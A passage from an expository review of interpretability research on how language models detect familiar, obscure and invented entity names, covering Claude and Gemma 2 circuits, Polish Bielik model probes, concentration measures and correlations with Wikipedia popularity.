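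Anthropic's summary describes these misfires as cases in which Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. That is simpler than what happened with Karpathy, whose field the model clearly knew. This simpler account has spread. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a finding, supported by interventions, that misfires of this suppression lead to hallucination. The original study's only evidence of a misfire in ordinary use is the question about Karpathy.

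Lindsey and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the circuit reflects a deeper awareness of what the model knows or only a plausible guess based on the entity involved. The Karpathy case favors the second reading, because a signal that tracked the particular fact would have been lower for the wrong title, while a signal based on the person would be the same for any question about him. The researchers conjecture that more advanced models may have more sophisticated circuits of this kind.

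Things other than familiarity can also move the model toward declining. In separate work on a Haiku model, Anthropic researchers found that asking it to play a child made an "I don't know" feature more active on a question it could answer in its ordinary role, so the feature in that case reflected what the character would know. Anthropic's later research on whether models can introspect cites the known and unknown entity circuits as early work on the mechanisms involved.

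### Whether Claude and Gemma 2 work the same way

Lindsey and colleagues write that their results corroborate those of Ferrando and colleagues, and that their "known entity" features are similar to the ones in Gemma 2. Both studies found features for familiar and unfamiliar names. In both, strengthening the familiar-name features could make a chat model invent facts, and inhibiting or deleting the unfamiliar-name features reduced refusals.

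Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B differ in which signal has the most control over whether they answer. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made Gemma decline a question about a well-known basketball player, while equivalent steering in Claude left the probability of "Basketball" at 99%. Strengthening the recognition signal greatly changed Claude's responses but reduced Gemma's refusals only slightly.

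Two different circuits could produce this behavior, and names that are clearly familiar or clearly unfamiliar cannot distinguish them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model declines whenever a total is above zero. U is the strength of its unfamiliar-name signal, and K is the strength of its recognition signal. A model that declines by default might use the total 4 + U − K, while one that needs a reason to decline might use U − K.

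| Name | U | K | Default to decline | No default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly unfamiliar | 3 | 0 | 7, declines | 3, declines |
| Famous | 0 | 8 | −4, answers | −8, answers |
| Faintly familiar | 0 | 1 | 3, declines | −1, answers |

The two models make the same predictions for clearly unfamiliar and famous names, and differ only when both signals are weak. A direct test would set both signals to zero on the same question and check whether the language model declines to answer.

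Without steering, Gemma 2 2B guessed on most of Che and Li's questions about unknown entities, which suggests that any default toward declining is weak in that model. The strength of the default probably depends on how a developer trains its chat models. On PopQA, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that Llama 3.2 3B declined 62.9% of questions and Qwen3-4B declined 1.7%. Lindsey and colleagues' finding may therefore hold only for models trained strongly against guessing.

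Che and Li's exchange experiments also suggest that chat models differ. Llama 3.1 8B behaved as though losing recognition at the name is enough to make it decline, but gaining it there is not enough to make it answer. Gemma 2 2B showed the opposite pattern. Llama's response to losing recognition matches a default to decline, but its response to gaining recognition differs from that of Claude, which answered once its "known answer" features were high, though at five times their ordinary level.

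In a further test, Che and Li changed an earlier layer so that an unknown entity looked known, which made the models refuse less. Restoring the original value along the familiarity direction at layer 15 brought back only 26% of the lost refusal in Llama and 9% in Gemma. Either most of the effect does not depend on that direction at layer 15, or later layers compensate for the edit.

Part of the disagreement may come from the methods. Attribution graphs hold attention weights fixed, so they could not show whether unfamiliar names also receive less attention in Claude, as they do in Gemma. Lindsey and colleagues describe the same limitation in a test that asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The features for opposites seemed to act by changing attention weights, which the graph did not show. Claude could therefore have both a default refusal that recognition suppresses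 and an effect on retrieval like the one in Gemma.

The two studies also measured features in different places. Ferrando and colleagues measured the Gemma features at the last token of the name. Claude's "known answer" features respond to questions the assistant can probably answer. They may belong to a later step that combines recognition of the name with the type of question, and a search confined to the name would miss them.

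In Gemma 2, a signal that a name is unfamiliar does not necessarily favor refusal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* examined the direction that best separates invented from real entities at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. This direction separated the two groups 6.9 times as far as random directions did on average. But it lowered the scores of refusal words, which makes an invented answer more likely. When the model was asked for the capital of the invented country Norlandia, its prediction at that layer gave about 99% probability to "Nor", the start of the country's name. Removing the detection signal left that prediction essentially unchanged. In Claude's graph, by contrast, the "unknown name" features feed the "can't answer" features directly.

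A default to decline might also cover more than missing knowledge. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals of harmful or private requests. They built 213 sets of four closely matched questions. Each set contains a question about something that does not exist or that nobody could verify, a request that is unsafe to fulfill, and an answerable version of each. For each kind of refusal, they averaged the difference between the model's vectors for the refused and answerable questions.

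These two directions were similar in Llama, Qwen and Gemma chat models, with a peak cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79, and they separated mainly in the upper layers. A probe trained on unsafe requests also identified the unanswerable questions with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on the unanswerable questions identified unsafe requests with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where 50% is chance. The two kinds of refusal therefore seem to share a step toward declining, and knowledge refusals seem to involve something more. Son and colleagues kept only questions that all six models handled as intended, which makes the comparison clean but leaves out the borderline names, where declining by default would matter most.

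Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude's refusals of harmful requests separately. These refusals also begin with "I", and they run through general "harmful request" features that receive input from features for particular dangers. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features, so Lindsey and colleagues suggest that chat training connected existing concepts. The default for unknown names probably has a similar origin, because it depends on features for the conversation format, and Claude showed no reluctance about Batkin when that format was absent.

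### A small check in English and Arabic

Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on Claude because Anthropic does not release the model's weights, but they can apply similar tools to open models. *Circuit-Tracer*, an open-source library, builds feature graphs and runs interventions. Its developers have tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

One person's small study of Gemma 2 2B, posted on an online forum, compared five pairs of known and invented entities in English and three in Arabic. It could test whether features from a famous name make the model treat an invented one as familiar. It could not test the claim that Claude declines by default and answers when it recognizes a name, because it used the base version of Gemma, which does not decline by default.

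For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model gave basketball a probability of 72.8%. For Batkin, it gave basketball 3.4% and ranked golf first. The author took the 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin and added them to the Batkin prompt at several strengths. In Arabic, the author used the features for Jordan's Arabic name and tracked the word for "ball".

| Strength | English: "basketball" | Arabic: "ball" |
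|---|---|---|
| none | 3.4% | 18.7% |
| 1× | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| 2× | 12.5% | 5.2% |
| 3× | not given | 0.7% |
| 5× | 1.6% | not given |
| 10× | 0.6% | not given |

At 2×, basketball became the English model's first choice, but its probability was only one in eight. Higher strengths eliminated the effect, and the Arabic version broke down at 2×. At 3× and above, it produced words from German, Spanish and other languages. The useful range is far below the 5× to 20× that Lindsey and colleagues used in Claude, though the two studies changed different numbers of features in different models.

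The result is weak evidence about recognition, because many of the thousands of features specific to Jordan must represent basketball itself. Adding them supplies the fact that he played basketball along with any sense of familiarity. The Arabic measure is even less specific, because the Arabic word for "ball" begins the names of several sports, including football.

The author's comparisons also gave evidence against a simple circuit. Deleting all 4,697 features lowered the probability of basketball for Jordan from 72.8% to 42.3%, but deleting the same number of random features lowered it by about as much. A smaller set of 106 features was active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein and for none of the invented names, roughly as expected of a general "known entity" group, but deleting these made almost no difference. The author concludes that recognition in this model seems to be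 spread over many features. However, the transcoders available for Gemma treat each layer separately, so they may have split up a group that a cross-layer dictionary would keep together.

In one Arabic case, the model associated a familiar name with a wrong fact, placing the Eiffel Tower in Dubai with a probability of 31.9%. Adding the tower's features at 2× strength to an invented landmark raised the probability of Dubai for that landmark from 2.8% to 7.5%.

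## Famous, obscure and invented names in four Polish models

The studies of Gemma 2 and Claude leave open whether a familiarity signal responds to recognition or to the unusual spelling of invented names. Obscure real names help separate these explanations, because their spelling is ordinary but a model's training data contains little about them.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a single-author preprint (Brzezinka, July 2026), compares famous, obscure and invented names in four chat models from Bielik, a family developed for Polish. The models have 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. The developers made the 7-billion model by removing parts of a larger Bielik and training the remainder to imitate the original, so it differs from the others in more than size.

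Brzezinka collected names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category. The famous names include the footballer Robert Lewandowski and the composer Fryderyk Chopin. The obscure ones are lower-league athletes, small villages and minor authors and performers. The invented ones follow Polish word formation, in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz", and are roughly as long as the famous ones. Unlike Ferrando and colleagues, Brzezinka assigned the labels by fame, without checking what each model could answer.

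Each prompt asked in Polish who or what the entity is and requested a one-sentence answer. Brzezinka read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. Reading them at the end of the name gave slightly better separation, but a rare string of letters affects the activations most there, so the last token of the prompt is the more cautious choice.

### Measuring how concentrated the activations are

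Brzezinka started from an analogy with physics. Retrieving a fact might strongly activate a small set of neurons, while making something up might spread the activity over many. Two measures of concentration test this idea without any training. Both use the activations a₁, a₂, … of the neurons in one MLP sublayer, and first convert them into shares of the total squared activation:

pᵢ = aᵢ² / (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

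The inverse participation ratio (IPR) and the spectral entropy S are then

IPR = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Concentrated activity gives a high IPR and a low S. The value 1/IPR is the effective number of active neurons. For example, if a sublayer has four neurons with activations of 4, 2, 2 and 1, the squared activations are 16, 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 25. Dividing each by 25 gives shares of 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, and the squares of these shares add up to an IPR of about 0.46.

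| Activations | IPR | Effective number of neurons | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 4, 2, 2, 1 | 0.46 | 2.2 | 1.00 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.39 |

Doubling every activation changes neither measure, because the shares stay the same. Both measures therefore ignore how active the sublayer is overall.

In real models, a few neurons have very large activations whatever the input, and they would dominate both measures. Brzezinka therefore capped activations at their 99th percentile. The results depend on the cap. In the smallest model, the entropy at layer 22 separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of about 0.94 at that cap, but only 0.51 when the cap was the 95th percentile. The best layer still reached 0.91 with the lower cap, so the signal was still present, but at a different layer.

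The AUROC values also do not confirm the analogy with physics. Brzezinka reports the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so the score is high whichever group has more concentrated activity. A score of 0.95 therefore shows that the two groups differ in concentration at some layer, but not that famous names activate fewer neurons.

### Three comparisons between the groups

For each comparison, Brzezinka took the better of the two measures at its best layer. The table below gives the results for athletes. Its last two columns show how well the number of tokens in a name separates the same groups, since the two smaller models split names into tokens differently from the two larger ones.

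| Comparison | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B | Token count, smaller two | Token count, larger two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.946 | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.972 | 0.681 | 0.612 |
| Famous and obscure | 0.989 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.694 | 0.518 |
| Obscure and invented | 0.699 | 0.741 | 0.824 | 0.806 | 0.515 | 0.638 |

The other three groups gave similar results. Across all of them, the measures separated famous from invented names at 0.95 to 1.00 and famous from obscure names at 0.96 to 1.00. A linear probe trained on the residual stream using the labels separated famous from invented names at 0.99 to 1.00.

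Choosing the best result from many inflates these numbers. The smallest model has 32 layers and two measures, which gives 64 chances of a high score. To estimate the effect, Brzezinka shuffled the labels 10,000 times and repeated the whole search each time, including the choice of layer and measure. In 95% of the shuffles, the best score was below about 0.70 to 0.72, depending on the model. A real signal has to exceed this permutation floor, not just 0.5. No shuffle reached the observed score for famous versus invented athletes. When Brzezinka chose the layer using half of the names and tested it on the other half, the average score was still 0.93 to 0.97.

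By this standard, the smallest model's separation of obscure from invented athletes, 0.699, is no better than chance selection. The separation is clearly above the floor in the 7-billion-parameter and 11-billion-parameter models. The probe separated the two groups at 0.82 to 0.91 in all four models, so even the smallest model's activations contain some difference between them.

### How much of the signal is spelling

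In three of the four models, the measures separate famous athletes from obscure ones at least as well as from invented ones, and in the fourth the two separations are almost identical. Because the obscure athletes' names are real, this rules out much of the objection that the measures only detect the strangeness of invented names.

Spelling may still have some effect, because famous names can also look different from obscure ones. In the two smaller models, famous athletes' names average 3.2 tokens and obscure ones 4.0, and token count alone separates the groups at 0.694. In the two larger models, token count barely separates the groups, at 0.518, while the activations still separate them at 0.97 to 1.00. Name length therefore can't explain the result in the larger models, although the frequency of particular name fragments might contribute.

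The comparison of obscure and invented names only partly answers the objection. If the measures reflected only familiarity, and the model had never learned anything about either group, the score should be close to the floor. Scores reached 0.82, so the two groups differ in some other way. Invented names may combine syllables in ways that real Polish names do not, or the larger models may have learned a little about some of the lower-league athletes. Brzezinka treats the 0.70 to 0.82 range as an upper limit on the contribution of spelling and plausibility, which leaves room for partial recognition. Users can't rely on the signal to determine whether an unfamiliar person exists.

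A follow-up strengthens the objection to the two concentration measures. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, compared invented Polish names with real ones from every level of popularity instead of only famous ones. In the 11-billion Bielik, the best concentration measure fell to 0.746, while a simple classifier given only short letter sequences from the names, without activations, reached up to 0.786. The measures' earlier high scores were largely due to the fame of the real names. A probe trained on separate names still reached 0.934, so the activations contain information about real and invented names that the letters alone do not.

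Brzezinka gave exactly the same names to two of Google's Gemma 4 models, which provides another check on whether spelling produces the signal. If it does, these models should show a broadly similar pattern across the four groups. Their measures separated famous from invented cities and writers at 0.92 to 1.00, but athletes and musicians at only 0.66 to 0.87. Many of the famous athletes and musicians are known mainly in Poland, and the smaller Gemma 4 model described only 3 of the 42 famous athletes correctly, and the larger only 7. This suggests that the signal depends on what a particular model has learned, though Gemma's tokenizer also splits the names differently.

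### How much depends on the wording of the question

The question about cities began with the Polish for "What is", while the questions about athletes, writers and musicians began with "Who is". To see whether this difference in wording matters, one can train a probe to separate famous from invented names in one group and test it on another. If the signal is general, the probe should work on both.

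Probes transferred almost perfectly between the three groups of people, with an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.998, but sometimes failed to transfer between cities and people. A probe trained on cities scored only 0.637 on athletes in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.652 on musicians in the 11-billion-parameter model. The cause could be the wording or a real difference between places and people.

Brzezinka therefore asked about cities and writers again with a neutral question, "What do you know about …?", which is grammatical for both. A probe trained on writers then scored 0.999 to 1.000 on cities in every model. Brzezinka concludes that the wording caused the earlier drop in scores on cities.

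Wording does not explain the whole drop. With the same neutral question, a probe trained on cities still did worse on writers, scoring 0.978 and 0.918 in the two smaller models and 0.825 and 0.816 in the two larger ones. Probes trained on cities had also given the weakest results in the original test, so the neutral question removed the drop in one direction but left a substantial one in the other. Brzezinka suggests that the vectors for cities vary less, so a probe fitted to them learns a boundary that suits other names poorly, but the experiment did not test this.

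In the follow-up, Brzezinka changed the question from Polish to English but kept the names in Polish. A probe trained on questions in one language kept 96% to 101% of its AUROC in the other. When the test names were also new to the probe, it kept 98% to 100% in the four Bielik models but only 74% to 93% in the two Gemma 4 models. The signal in Bielik is therefore not tied to the Polish question. Because the names were not changed, the test provides little evidence about whether a model would recognize the same entity under a translated or transliterated name.

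### Recognition and accuracy as models grow

Brzezinka also measured how often the Bielik models describe the famous athletes correctly. Each model gave five answers per athlete, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 graded both strictly and leniently. The strict grade depended only on whether the answer was factually correct. The lenient grade required the right identity and sport and counted invented major achievements as errors, but did not penalize harmless omissions or answers cut off at the 64-token limit.

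The table compares these counts with the separation of famous from invented athletes.

| Model | Best concentration measure | Probe | Strict, all 5 answers correct | Lenient, all 5 correct | Lenient, at least 3 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 19 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 | 36 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 | 34 of 42 |
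| 11B | 0.972 | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 | 41 of 42 |

The smallest model separated famous from invented athletes almost as well as the largest, but at least one of its five answers about each famous athlete was incorrect. Small models often identified the athlete correctly but added an invented detail, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won. A model can therefore recognize a name without having reliable facts about the person.

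Two features of the design exaggerate the contrast. Famous and invented names are easy to tell apart, so the recognition score is already at its ceiling in the smallest model. Brzezinka acknowledges this and writes that recognition might still improve with size on a harder test. The strict count also requires all five answers about an athlete to be right, so a model whose answers were each correct 80% of the time, independently of one another, would pass for only about a third of athletes. On the most lenient count, the 4.5-billion model is already right on 36 of the 42.

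The grading has weaknesses. The strict judge worked from a one-line instruction, and any verdict the software could not read counted as incorrect. Claude models did all the grading, so a gap in their knowledge of Polish sport would affect every count. But such errors are unlikely to produce a rise from 0 to 19, and the lenient counts also rise steeply.

If the signal tracked accuracy, it should also separate the famous athletes that a model describes correctly from those it gets wrong. Brzezinka found no reliable separation. In the 1.5-billion model, which got 19 athletes right and 23 wrong by the most lenient count, the probe scored 0.584, below the score from a single random shuffle of the labels. In the 11-billion model the probe reached 0.929, but only nine athletes were in the wrong group. The concentration measures scored 0.681 there, slightly below a simple baseline, the entropy of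 the model's first answer token. With only 42 athletes, the experiment could easily miss a moderate signal.

Recognition and accuracy are correlated over a wider range of names. When Brzezinka used real entities from every level of popularity, the probe trained on real and invented names predicted which ones the 11-billion-parameter Bielik mostly got wrong, with an AUROC of 0.764. Obscure entities are both less recognizable and harder to describe correctly. Among famous names, recognition varies little, so it can't explain much of the variation in accuracy.

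Semantic entropy measures how consistent a model's answers are. It groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are, so a model that gives five conflicting biographies scores high. With five answers per athlete, Brzezinka found that semantic entropy separated famous from invented names at 0.71 to 0.83, well below the activation measures. It separated correct from incorrect answers at 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. That second result covers all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, so it is an easier test than separating correct from incorrect answers among famous athletes alone, which the activation measures failed to do.

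### Familiar places that do not exist

The famous names in the Bielik study belong to real people and places, so comparing them with invented names cannot show whether the signal reflects familiarity or existence. The results for obscure real names suggest familiarity, because the model responds to these names much more like invented ones even though they belong to real entities. Brzezinka did not include famous fictional characters such as Harry Potter, who would be the opposite case because they are familiar but do not exist.

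*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) studies fictional places, medicines and words, which are the closest equivalent. It compares a model's activations for statements about familiar fiction with its activations for true statements and for statements about things it has never encountered. The study covers 16 open Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters.

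The statements are about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words, in positive and negated forms. Dies and colleagues took the true, false and synthetic statements from an earlier dataset by two of them, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad. The synthetic statements use names that a program generated from letter patterns. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad searched databases and the web to check that these names did not match real ones. Dies and colleagues built the fictional statements themselves, using material such as settlements in books, films and games, and words from Roald Dahl's stories and the invented languages Dothraki and Na'vi. As a control, they also used noise, meaning random vectors with the same average and spread as real activations.

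They compared the activations for each type with those for true statements using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to match another. The table shows averages over the 16 models.

| Type | Example | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Palembang is in the Dominican Republic | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Synthetic | Norminsk is in Jamoates | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
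| Fictional | Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean | 2.28 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| Noise | random vectors | 1.37 | 1.30 | 1.09 |

Synthetic statements lie nearly as close to the true ones as false statements do. Fictional statements lie much further away, and in two of the three subjects even further than noise. If familiarity made a statement look true inside the model, fictional statements would lie closer to the true ones than synthetic statements do.

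Style could explain part of this distance, since fictional names differ from real ones in their letter pairs, while synthetic names closely match the real ones. But the letter pairs differ least for cities, where the distance in activations is largest. In Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, fictional statements lie close to true and false ones.

To test how firmly the models separate true statements from others, Dies and colleagues trained a probe to tell them apart. They then relabeled either the synthetic or the fictional statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many genuinely true statements it classified differently. Only the probe changed, so this "stability" describes how the language model's activations are arranged, not whether its judgments change.

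Relabeling synthetic statements changed how the probe classified 4.8% of the true statements about cities, 12.2% of those about medicines and 40.6% of those about words. Relabeling fictional statements changed the classification of 1.1%, 1.3% and 8.2%, respectively. Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar content shifts the boundary of truth more than familiar fiction does.

These totals also count true statements that the probe had rejected and now accepts. The more serious change is a retraction, in which the probe stops classifying a true statement as true. In a revised version of the study, which extends the test to 21 models and uses two sets of synthetic statements, the difference in retractions is much smaller.

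| Subject | Synthetic, 16 models | Fictional, 16 models | Synthetic, 21 models | Fictional, 21 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% and 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% and 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Words | 32.7% | 4.1% | 4.1% and 4.7% | 4.2% |

The revised results for cities are reversed, with fictional statements causing more retractions. For words, the large gap has almost disappeared. The number of statements may also have affected the original comparison. It used 1,752 synthetic statements about cities and only 700 fictional ones, so relabeling the synthetic set changes far more of the probe's training data. The results also depend on the type of probe. When the 16-model version used a simpler probe, based on the difference between average activations, relabeling fictional statements caused the most changes. Dies and colleagues attribute this to that probe's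 sensitivity to distant groups.

The revised version also checks that the fictional statements are more familiar to a model than the synthetic ones. It measures familiarity by the probability that the model assigns to the last part of a statement, such as the country in which a city lies. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, this probability averaged 0.236 for true statements about cities, 0.167 for fictional ones and about 0.02 for synthetic ones. For medicines, the averages were 0.378, 0.057 and 0.031, so the fictional medicines were barely more familiar than the synthetic ones.

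This measure depends heavily on the location named in the statement. Many fictional cities lie in real places, such as Quahog in Rhode Island, while Norminsk lies in an invented country. "Rhode Island" is easier for any model to predict than "Jamoates", whether or not the model recognizes the city. False statements about real cities also scored nearly as high as true ones (0.229 against 0.236). A high score therefore shows that the words are predictable, but not that the model knows the entity.

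These models seem to separate familiarity from truth, at least for places. They can assign high probability to the words of a fictional statement even when its activations are far from those of true statements. However, this evidence concerns whole statements, and a probe trained on truth does not measure whether a model recognizes a name. Applying Brzezinka's probe to the names of famous fictional characters would be a more direct test. If the probe grouped Harry Potter with the famous athletes, its signal would reflect how much a model has read about someone, but if it grouped him with the invented names, the signal would at least partly reflect whether the person exists.

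## How familiarity rises with how often an entity was seen

The first Bielik study used famous, obscure and invented names, which cover only three levels of exposure. That is too few to tell whether recognition appears all at once after a model has seen a name often enough, or keeps growing with further mentions.

Earlier work had shown that accuracy rises with exposure. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) found that models answered questions more accurately when the subject's Wikipedia page had more views. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% with about 10 such documents to above 55% with about 10,000. Both studies measured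 answers and did not look for an internal signal of recognition.

### Ten bands of popularity

Brzezinka designed the follow-up study to cover intermediate points on the scale. It used the same four types of entity (athletes, cities, writers and musicians). For each type, Brzezinka ranked entities that have a Polish Wikipedia article by the article's pageviews over 12 months, sampled 30 from each tenth of the ranking, and added 60 invented names. This gave 1,200 real names and 240 invented ones. Token count alone barely separates the two groups (AUROC 0.50 to 0.57).

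The twelve chat models come from the Bielik, PLLuM, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families and have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. PLLuM's developers continued pretraining existing models, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo, on Polish text. Gemma 4 and Qwen3 are multilingual, with no particular emphasis on Polish.

For each model and type, Brzezinka trained a probe on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt to separate names in the three most popular bands from invented names. She or he then used the probe's estimated probability that a name is real as the familiarity score for names in all ten bands. Each name in the training set got its score from a version of the probe trained without that name.

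Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures whether the score rises with popularity. It replaces each value with its rank and compares the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of entities and d is the difference between an entity's two ranks. This form assumes no ties. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and reversed rankings give −1. The table shows an invented example with five entities.

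| Entity | Pageviews | Rank | Familiarity score | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 200 | 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3,000 | 3 | 0.60 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 40,000 | 4 | 0.55 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 500,000 | 5 | 0.90 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. ρ depends only on the order, so it doesn't matter that entity E has 50,000 times as many views as entity A.

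Brzezinka calculated ρ among the real entities only and averaged it over the four types. The table also gives the result for the concentration measures from the first study.

| Model | Parameters | ρ, probe | ρ, concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 1.5B | 0.351 | 0.367 |
| Bielik | 4.5B | 0.431 | 0.434 |
| Bielik | 7B | 0.441 | 0.405 |
| Bielik | 11B | 0.567 | 0.381 |
| PLLuM | 4B | 0.294 | −0.002 |
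| PLLuM | 8B | 0.359 | 0.280 |
| PLLuM | 12B | 0.277 | 0.273 |
| Gemma 4 | 4B | 0.093 | 0.111 |
| Gemma 4 | 12B | 0.092 | 0.189 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B | 0.076 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3 | 4B | −0.005 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3 | 14B | 0.111 | 0.130 |

The probe's score rises with popularity in all the Bielik and PLLuM models and hardly at all in the others. If the score and popularity were both normally distributed, a ρ of 0.57 would mean that the score ranks about 70% of random pairs of real entities correctly by popularity. A ρ of 0.1 would mean about 53%, compared with 50% by chance.

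Training the probe on popular names does not by itself produce the correlation. Brzezinka acknowledges that such training could in principle make the score depend on popularity, but the scores for Gemma 4 and Qwen3 barely follow popularity, even though their probes were trained in the same way.

Gemma 4 and Qwen3 still separate real names from invented ones, with AUROCs of 0.871 and 0.859 for their largest models, even though these models' scores are nearly flat across the ten bands. The probes probably respond partly to differences between real and invented Polish names that have little to do with what the model has learned about the entities. Scores would also be flat if a model recognized all 1,200 entities equally well, but that is implausible for villages and minor musicians whose articles almost nobody reads.

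### The effect of more Polish text

Size does not explain the differences between families. The correlation grows with size within Bielik, but in Qwen3 it stays near zero from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The seven Polish-adapted models have an average correlation 0.315 higher than the other five, and no other split of the twelve models into groups of seven and five gives as large a gap. But models in the same family share training data and methods, and Brzezinka notes that the effective sample is therefore closer to four families than to twelve models.

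The best evidence comes from comparing two PLLuM models with the models their developers started from. Each pair has the same architecture, tokenizer and size.

| Starting model | ρ before | PLLuM model | ρ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.102 | PLLuM 12B | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.193 | PLLuM 8B | 0.359 |

The correlation rose by about 0.17 in both pairs. With 300 entities per type, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.06, and an average over four types has a standard error of about 0.03. A difference of 0.17 between two models is therefore about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The concentration measures also rose, by 0.094 and 0.223.

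Brzezinka attributes these increases to the Polish pretraining alone, but the models in each pair also differ in PLLuM's own chat training. Chat training usually involves far less text, which would have to mention many Polish athletes and villages to have this effect. A more important gap is that Brzezinka did not count how often the 1,200 names appear in PLLuM's Polish text. The pairs show that more Polish text makes the score follow popularity more closely, but it is only a plausible inference that exposure to the names themselves is the reason.

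*Bielik 11B v3* (2026), the developers' report on the largest Bielik model, gives similar evidence from a benchmark of knowledge about Polish language and culture. The 11-billion-parameter model scored 71.83%, slightly above DeepSeek V3 (71.00%), which has 685 billion parameters. A model's knowledge of Poland seems to depend on its Polish training data at least as much as on its size.

### A switch or a quantity

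In Bielik 11B, the average score rises through the whole range of popularity. This could happen because familiarity is a matter of degree, or because the model either recognizes a name or does not, and recognizes more of the popular ones. Suppose recognized names score 0.9 and unrecognized names score 0.1. If the model recognizes 30% of the names in a low-popularity band and 80% of those in a high one, the averages are 0.34 and 0.74. The average can therefore rise smoothly even though no name has an intermediate score. Spearman's ρ cannot distinguish the two cases either, because popular entities score higher on average in both.

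The distribution of scores within each band would help settle whether familiarity is an on-off switch or a quantity, since a switch would produce two clusters. Brzezinka's pilot study offers some evidence for a quantity. On the 336 real names from the first study, the score had an average ρ of 0.75 with pageviews across six models, and Brzezinka reports that the correlation persisted among the famous names alone. A switch should be on for nearly all of those names, so their scores would vary little with pageviews. The overall correlation of 0.75 is higher than any in the larger study partly because the pilot's names came from two groups at opposite ends of the scale, which makes them easy to rank.

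Another possibility is that recognition begins only above a threshold and then grows. Ferrando and colleagues' known-entity feature in Gemma 2 behaves this way, but its cutoff comes from the design of the dictionary, so it is not evidence that the model itself has a threshold.

### Accuracy across the bands

Brzezinka also tested whether the models know more about popular entities. Each family's largest model gave five answers about each of 240 real entities, 24 from each popularity band, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each answer was factually correct. In Bielik 11B, the share of correct answers rose from 0.06 in the least popular band to 0.68 in the most popular.

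The other models knew much less. PLLuM 12B reached 0.43 in the top band and was weak everywhere else. Qwen3 14B reached only 0.16 there and made up confident answers to the rest. Gemma 4 12B often declined to answer, and the judge counted about 88% of its refusals as correct, which made it seem equally accurate in every band. On the questions it did answer, its accuracy rose from 0.00 to 0.25 across the bands.

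A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, agreed with the first on 89.8% of 960 answers, and Bielik's accuracy rose with popularity under both judges. The exact figures are uncertain because each band has 24 entities, but a rise from 0.06 to 0.68 is too large to be noise.

Familiarity and accuracy might rise together simply because both depend on popularity, so Brzezinka tested whether the familiarity score still predicted wrong answers after controlling for Wikipedia pageviews and entity type. It did in Bielik 11B (p = 0.013) and in Qwen3 14B (p < 0.001). The score therefore gives some information about a model's knowledge that pageviews do not, perhaps because it reflects the model's training text more closely than pageviews do.

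### Pageviews and training counts

Researchers often use pageviews because they are easy to obtain. Mallen and colleagues chose pageviews because counting how often entities appear in a training corpus requires identifying them across billions of tokens, and because developers often keep their training data private.

Pageviews measure what people read, while a model's exposure to an entity depends on what people wrote and what the developers collected. Brzezinka's pageviews also cover a recent 12-month period, whereas the models' training data ends earlier. An athlete who became famous last year may have many views but few mentions in the training data. Some entities in the lowest band have no views, so pageviews cannot rank them against each other.

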